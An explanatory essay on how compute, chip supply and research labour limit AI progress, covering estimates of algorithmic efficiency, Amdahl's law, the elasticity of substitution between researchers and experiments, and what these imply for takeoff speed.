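# Compute, energy and research effort as limits on AI progress, and what they imply for takeoff speed

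## The inputs to AI progress and the meaning of takeoff speed

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when developers train models with more computing power (compute) and when researchers find methods that get more out of existing compute. Supplying compute requires manufacturing specialised chips, installing them in data centres and powering them, all of which costs money. Better methods come from research, which until recently meant people having ideas, writing code and testing the results on those same chips.

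AI systems now do a good deal of this research work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce still more capable AI. Takeoff speed usually means how quickly this process would take AI from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree widely about how fast that would be, and much of the disagreement concerns how much limits on chips, power, money and time would slow progress once research labour was plentiful.

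### From an idea to a working model

A researcher at an AI company might suspect that a change to the training procedure would let a language model, a system that learns to predict text, reach the same quality with less computation. Someone then has to state the idea precisely, decide what test would confirm it and write the code. This work is research labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides such labour between scientists and engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, look for bugs and assemble datasets. Work done by AI also counts as research labour, but the AI needs chips to run on. The compute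 that finished models use while running is called inference compute.

The team then trains a handful of small models with the change and without it. If the gain holds up, they repeat the test at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do little for a big one. These trials use experiment compute and can take up far more of a company's chips than the final training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments, defined broadly as training that did not directly shape a released model.

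A change that survives its tests goes, along with many others, into the final training run of the model that the company plans to deploy. This run can last months and uses training compute and data, another input that could run short. Afterwards the model runs on inference compute, answering customers' questions and writing their software, and the customers' payments help to buy more chips. The company's own staff also use the model, often before its public release, as Toner and colleagues report, so it supplies part of the research labour behind the next idea.

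Experiments, training and inference largely compete for the same stock of chips. A company can reassign chips from customers to experiments in an afternoon, but it can't expand its computing capacity that quickly if doing so requires new chip factories, power plants or data centres. Each of these has a lead time, the wait between the decision to build and the first output.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

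Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. If a model of a certain quality took 100 units of compute last year and takes 50 now, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year.

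Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company quadruples the compute in its largest training run over a year, and its researchers make training 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows tenfold (4 × 2.5). The new model should then be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on ten times the old compute. If training compute stayed the same, effective compute would still grow 2.5-fold.

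These figures are close to the historical ones. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, which use data from the research group Epoch, report that over about a decade the compute in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year and algorithms improved roughly 2.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending on the largest runs, which rose about 3.2-fold a year, while the price of a given amount of compute fell by only about a fifth a year.

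Effective compute is a rough measure of overall progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, separates efficiency improvements, where a new system does what an older one did with less compute, from capability improvements, where it does something the older one did badly or could not do. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much extra training compute that was worth. Forethought suspects that capability improvements may have mattered more than the efficiency gains that researchers can measure. If so, the usual figures understate what research has contributed.

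### Complements, substitutes and Amdahl's law

Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without more of the other. Research labour and experiment compute are partly substitutes and partly complements. A team short of chips can make up for some of the shortage by choosing its experiments more carefully, but it still has to train models to test its ideas about training. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, and much of the argument about AI research depends on its value.

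The extreme case, in which no replacement is possible, follows a rule from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share out. If half of a job cannot go any faster, the whole can at most go twice as fast, however quick the other half becomes. In general, when a share p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

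1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If the improvable part takes half of the job's original time (p = 0.5), speeding it up tenfold makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and speeding it up a thousandfold makes the job just under twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues find the same limit on algorithmic progress. In one of their models, training relies on two processes that each use compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If both start out using the same amount, even eliminating the compute used by the improvable process would only double efficiency. They therefore expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", with rapid gains on the parts of model-building that AI handles well, then a stall unless AI begins to help with the rest. Some parts also have low limits of their own. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can improve by at most a factor of two.

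Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for a laboratory that never reorganises its work, because it assumes that the job stays the same while part of it speeds up. But a laboratory with abundant research labour and a fixed number of chips would presumably choose its experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so experiments may not stay slow.

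### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

People use the word "bottleneck" for the input whose increase would help most today. They also use it for the input that would cap progress if research labour became nearly unlimited. These can be different inputs. Take a project that needs eight days of coding and then two days of waiting for experiments to finish:

| Change | Length of project |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
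| Coding twice as fast | 6 days |
| Experiments twice as fast | 9 days |
| Coding instantaneous | 2 days |
| Coding instantaneous, experiments twice as fast | 1 day |

A manager with money for only one improvement should spend it on making coding faster. But faster coding can't make the project more than five times as fast, because the experiments still take two of the original ten days. Once coding is more than four times as fast as it was, the experiments take up most of the time, so speeding them up becomes the priority.

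So evidence about one kind of bottleneck can mislead us about the other. If a research director would rather hire ten good people than buy another thousand chips, that shows what a little more labour is worth now, but not how much a million AI researchers could do with the chips already installed. Conversely, a laboratory whose staff complain every day about queues for chips may still have plenty of room to run its experiments with less compute.

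The same arithmetic separates labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research labour of a laboratory's staff, from the progress speed-up, the factor by which capabilities improve faster than before. Linch (2026), in the newsletter post *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives three reasons why the speed-up is normally much smaller than the uplift: AI assistance adds research labour without directly adding chips or data, researchers pursue the easiest ideas first, and every later experiment draws on the same limited compute. Doubling the pace of progress therefore takes far more than doubling research labour. Linch compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to a bomb.

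### What takeoff speed measures

The compute-centric slides distinguish capabilities takeoff, or how quickly AI itself improves around and beyond human level, from impact takeoff, or how quickly its effects on the world grow. Here, "takeoff speed" means the speed of capabilities takeoff. The two kinds of takeoff could happen at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where answers can be easy to check, but only slowly better at the wider range of economic work.

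Other definitions are based on economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) that a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. To see whether past growth fit this pattern, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used estimates of historical world output to check whether every doubling had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. The group found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which any output figure is very uncertain.

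A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be fast, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that many readers took the word to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time, when Christiano's followers mainly meant a smooth one, without a sudden jump. A smooth takeoff could even finish sooner, because useful AI would have been helping with AI development for longer.

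How much physical limits constrain an acceleration in AI progress depends on which inputs the acceleration needs. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster while outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, stay constant. If better algorithms and data alone can drive it on existing hardware, the result is what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, which Forethought thinks could lead to dramatically more capable systems within months. If the acceleration also needs more chips, its speed is limited by how fast people or machines can build the factories to make them and the power plants to run them.

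### The debate before 2023

The idea of a runaway process goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be, and how much effort and equipment the next would take. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in an exchange later collected in a book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*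 retells it, Hanson expected a gradual process like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and each invention opening the way to others. Even so, he forecast that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the dispute as one about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement in its own thinking. The process fizzles if returns are low, but with high returns an AI could advance a long way by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing computers before anyone had to build a new chip factory.

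Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a simpler argument for the gradual view. Making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. Christiano thought this pattern had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He thought the best counterargument came from comparing humans with chimpanzees, since if the last step before human-level AI is as useless for science as a chimpanzee, nothing much will happen until the final step. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will make every intermediate system as useful as they can. Neither argument included quantities of chips, money or staff. In the early 2020s researchers began to add them, using models in which effective compute determines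 what AI can do. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, going from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them takes about three years, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. The compute-centric slides include a guess that superintelligence would more likely than not follow within another year. They also list what could delay it: too little compute for experiments, physical limits on better chips, and the time needed to build new chip factories.

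## How much past progress came from compute and how much from research

Companies can count their chips and staff, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency. They compare models released at different dates and estimate how much less training compute the newer ones needed to perform equally well. Their estimates differ widely, partly because good data are scarce and partly because researchers count different things.

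### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The best-known estimate covers pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered prediction scores on standard texts for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error, or loss (L), its number of adjustable parameters (N) and the amount of text it trained on (D):

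L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model trained with later methods is treated as if it had more parameters and more training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

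That figure leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to include it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a 3.3-fold rise each year. In two families of models whose members share methods but differ in size, they found that the time horizon rises with roughly the 0.45 power of training compute. A 3.3-fold rise therefore takes about 14 times the effective compute. If growth in training compute supplies a factor of four, better methods have to supply the other factor of 3.5, which is also their estimate.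 They acknowledge that two model families provide limited evidence for the exponent.

Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, now makes a much higher guess of around tenfold a year for the whole of training, including better data. He gives this figure in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a judgement he formed after looking at many estimates, which run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Comparisons between individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out at a 244-million-fold gain a year. Even on the common capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons at fixed training compute give gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

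*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier model BERT using 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A company at the frontier has no larger model to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast better methods advance the frontier.

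| Estimate | What it counts | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, judged by time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's essay) | All training, including better data | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | |

With updated data, the range for the 2024 study widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, according to Epoch AI's essay.

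If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold, compute's share falls to 38%. Ho and colleagues concluded that compute contributed more than algorithms between 2012 and 2023. These results all assume that gains from methods and gains from compute are separate and multiply together, which may be wrong.

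### Growth in chips and staff

The efficiency gains came from research that used more chips and more people every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. These chips serve customers as well as research, so they are only a rough guide to the compute used for experiments.

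Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues use a lower figure of 1.6-fold for OpenAI. Both figures cover all employees, and the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

Research inputs roughly tripled each year, and so did algorithmic efficiency by the 2024 estimate, so each doubling of inputs came with about one doubling of efficiency. If Ho's newer guess of tenfold a year is right, each doubling of inputs came with about two. This difference matters a great deal for whether faster research could sustain itself.

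### The search for the sources of the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain found by Ho and colleagues at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the inventions behind it. They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer (the network design, introduced in 2017, that underlies today's language models), swapped its modern parts for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

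Most parts made little difference. The biggest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps had an effect of less than 5%.

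The gains also did not multiply when combined. Four changes that should together have improved efficiency 3.55-fold improved it only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, came to a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and one further change to the Transformer raised the total to about 76-fold, which still left a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

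They then asked whether the gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, 1.9 is the irreducible loss and k is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that its advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage. Within the range of the experiments it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold, and the curves imply about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, a Transformer with its post-2017 improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one.

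Gundlach and colleagues identify a second scale-dependent innovation, meaning one whose benefit changes with the amount of compute. It is a change in the advice on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into model size, but the 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow equally. The choice makes little difference at around the scale of the original experiments, but following the older advice wastes more compute as budgets grow.

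Extrapolating to a typical 2023 training run of about 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOP) gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions would have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

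Measured progress in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer finds one improved version of the Transformer in the first year and afterwards only trains it with more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but it stays at a constant twofold gain over the ordinary Transformer. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily without a steady stream of new ideas.

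The totals depend heavily on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, then extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that two innovations dominate is more reliable, since it held in every variation they tried. It may even be too cautious, because they treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Later studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimate that the gain is sevenfold or twentyfold at large scales and grows with compute.

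Data could account for much of what remains, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers now train on text chosen for the skills they care about. An older model such as Llama 2 may well do better than the newer Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenues of around $1 billion. He believes most of that money comes from the big laboratories. Ho finds this argument persuasive for the most recent period, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

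### Ideas that pay off only with more compute

If many of the best ideas help more at larger scale, freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress even with unlimited research labour. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every seven months as compute grew, but would have halved about every 13 months if compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the remaining progress would have come from the Transformer.

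Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If a laboratory has T = 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles its capability, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. A million AI researchers could then produce much better algorithms without raising capability, because there would be too few chips to exploit them.

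Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divided past innovations into compute-dependent ones and compute-independent ones, which help at any model size. His team reviewed successive models in the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families and tested several techniques on a small version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a 3.5-fold gain. He estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative improvement. But his team tested only one model size, so this division rests largely on their reading of the literature.

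An idea that needs large compute to be useful may not need it to be discovered. The Transformer is the clearest case of an idea that benefits from scale, yet its advantage over the LSTM was already about eightfold in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, so a team with modest hardware could have noticed it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, was harder to appreciate. Josephson reports that researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

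Reasoning training may be even harder to develop on small models. It rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so a model that almost never reaches one has little to learn from. Forethought considers it likely that such methods depend strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is at scale. In one study Forethought cites, filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute.

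DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model built under American export controls on chips, fits either view. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Clever methods evidently replaced a lot of compute. But Josephson notes that the most important of these methods work best at large scale, so a lab with much less hardware than DeepSeek might have gained little from them.

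### Was growing compute necessary?

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model quantified the earlier debate, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most researchers could use a few years ago. Both could be right, because progress may require increasingly large experiments without requiring frontier-scale ones.

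A deeper objection, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A company that will never have a thousand times more compute has little use for an idea that helps only at that scale, and could not test it anyway. If compute stayed limited, researchers might instead look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. On this view, growing compute shaped the direction of research, but progress could have been about as fast without that growth.

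This is plausible, but nobody has shown that many such methods exist. Ho suspects that they are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more of them already. That argument is weaker if few people had a reason to search. Better data and better training tasks are perhaps the most likely route to large gains at fixed compute, although those gains could also depend on scale.

Scale-dependence could even make a future acceleration stronger. Forethought points out that more compute may make new kinds of ideas available, so there might be a much richer set to find at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^27. A laboratory that held its compute fixed at the higher level would then have more left to discover than we would expect from past progress.

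### Inputs that rose together

We cannot tell from past data which of these accounts is right, because compute, the number of researchers and efficiency all rose at once. Suppose each tripled every year. Efficiency could then have been proportional to compute, to the number of researchers, or to the square root of their product, and all three rules would fit the data perfectly. But if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed, efficiency would not change under the first rule, would rise a thousandfold under the second, and would rise about 32-fold under the third.

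Forecasts can depend heavily on whether algorithmic progress is attributed to compute or to research labour. To keep their model simple, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so if growth in compute halves, growth in time horizons does too. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028, they forecast that AI will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. A model driven by research labour could fit the same past data but predict a shorter delay if AI supplied enough of the labour.

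More observations of the same kind would not solve the problem, because companies choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives the example of a company whose methods are so good that it can beat its rivals with a modest amount of training data, so it has little reason to gather more. A statistical comparison will then underestimate the value of training data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which stands in for better algorithms. If instead the companies with the best methods also use the most training data, the comparison will overestimate the value of data and attribute too little to better algorithms.

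The error could be large. Controlled experiments give an exponent on data (β in the first formula above) of about 0.37, while the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Whitfill calculates that this gap could mean the study overstates the growth rate of efficiency by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold gain a year would shrink to about 13%. He calls this a first pass, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, varying the link between data and algorithm quality only moderately made true growth of 45% a year appear as anything from 16.5% to 93%.

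Whitfill proposes running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where something outside a company's control changed its supply of compute. Such cases may become more common. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. If AI labour keeps growing much faster than the stock of chips, data from the next few years should make the effects of compute and research easier to separate than data from the last ten years did.

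## How researchers and experiments combine

Suppose AI gave a laboratory a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips. Its research might go ten times as fast or only twice as fast, depending on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Economists model such problems with a standard formula based on the elasticity of substitution.

### How laboratories divide their compute

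Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It also estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Research may have taken a larger share since then. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

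In September 2026 Anthropic also published figures on how it divides its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. The company estimated that between 13 and 20 July, AI-driven research used about 12% of its research and development compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Such figures show how much a company values experiments today, but not how well it could do research with the same chips and a hundred times the labour.

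### The constant-elasticity formula

Let L be research labour, C experiment compute and Y the pace of algorithmic progress, each set to 1 at today's level. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES, is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters at today's levels, where 1% more labour speeds up progress by about a% and 1% more compute speeds it up by about (1 − a)%. The other parameter, ρ, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements if ρ is negative (σ below 1). At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, Y = L^a × C^(1−a).

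When ρ is negative, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress. Suppose compute stays at C = 1 while labour grows without limit. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero (with ρ = −1, for example, it is just 1/L), so the labour term disappears and the formula leaves

Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even unlimited research labour could at most double the pace of progress. The table gives the pace for several values of σ, with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

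| σ | ρ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

The rows from σ = 0.71 to σ = 1 are similar with ten times the labour but differ by a factor of almost 200 with a million times the labour. AI could therefore help a laboratory's research at about the same rate for some time whichever value in this range is correct, even though the eventual outcomes would be very different.

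Economists have estimated σ for many ordinary industries, using physical capital, such as machinery, in place of compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson puts those estimates between ρ = −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing to conclude that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

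### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method uses prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries. How much more it uses depends on σ. Under the CES formula, minimising cost gives

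ln(C/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of human staff, w is their wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by about 20% when σ is 2, but by only about 5% when σ is 0.5.

In the first version, C is the amount of research compute. Over the period, the price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies' compute per researcher rose proportionally more. This gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling on progress.

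Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support, because larger models may need larger tests. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by the compute in the company's training runs, then multiplying by a constant to allow for tests smaller than a full run. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

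The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If the price of compute halves while training runs grow tenfold, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is becoming more expensive behaves as if it has no good substitute for it.

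Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Whitfill and Wu report two standard errors for each estimate. Even with the larger one, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 in the first version and below about 0.7 in the second.

Each version has a serious problem. The first uses raw compute. If that were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left the estimate of σ roughly the same, but the estimate changed completely. The second relies on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

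An error in the ratio would be harmless if it were the same every year, since it would only change the constant, but a ratio that changed over time would matter a great deal. Fixing the ratio at one third also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second version has to be used to estimate how companies trade labour against something that never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why this version fits the data so well.

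The staff counts also include people in operations and product teams, much of the wage data comes from job postings and similar sources, and the model treats all researchers as equally able. The companies were also scaling up for reasons that had little to do with prices. I would not use either number in a forecast, but comparing them shows that much depends on whether research needs a certain amount of compute or a certain number of experiments close to the size of the best models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 makes self-sustaining acceleration implausible.

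### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually stop a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks there is a good chance it would do so only in the late stages. Several of his reasons concern what a laboratory could do with abundant research labour. It could run smaller and better-chosen experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software involved. He points out that a washing machine factory with too many workers has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may overstate how tightly compute constrains progress. A laboratory could also put more effort into improvements that need few experiments, such as better software tools around an existing model. It needs only one route to progress that does not run short of compute.

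He also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of experiment compute and a useful test takes 10 units, so it can run 100 tests. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a test with a model of the same quality takes 5 units, and the laboratory can run 200. The supply of experiments therefore grows even though the number of chips stays fixed.

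A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. If the laboratory's largest training run takes 500 units, the same 1,000 units are enough for two runs of that size both before and after the improvement. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about their second version, in which better algorithms make the final run and the experiments more effective in equal proportion. Davidson responds with his point that researchers can extrapolate from small tests, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute.

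I think his doubts about borrowing σ from other industries are well founded. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range, and economists chose it largely because it is mathematically convenient.

Most of the estimates also measure short-run effects, and longer-run studies find higher values. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses can't make good use of a sudden supply of workers until they invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. In a factory this might take decades. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work within days or weeks, in which case the relevant value of σ would be the long-run one, which is close to 1.

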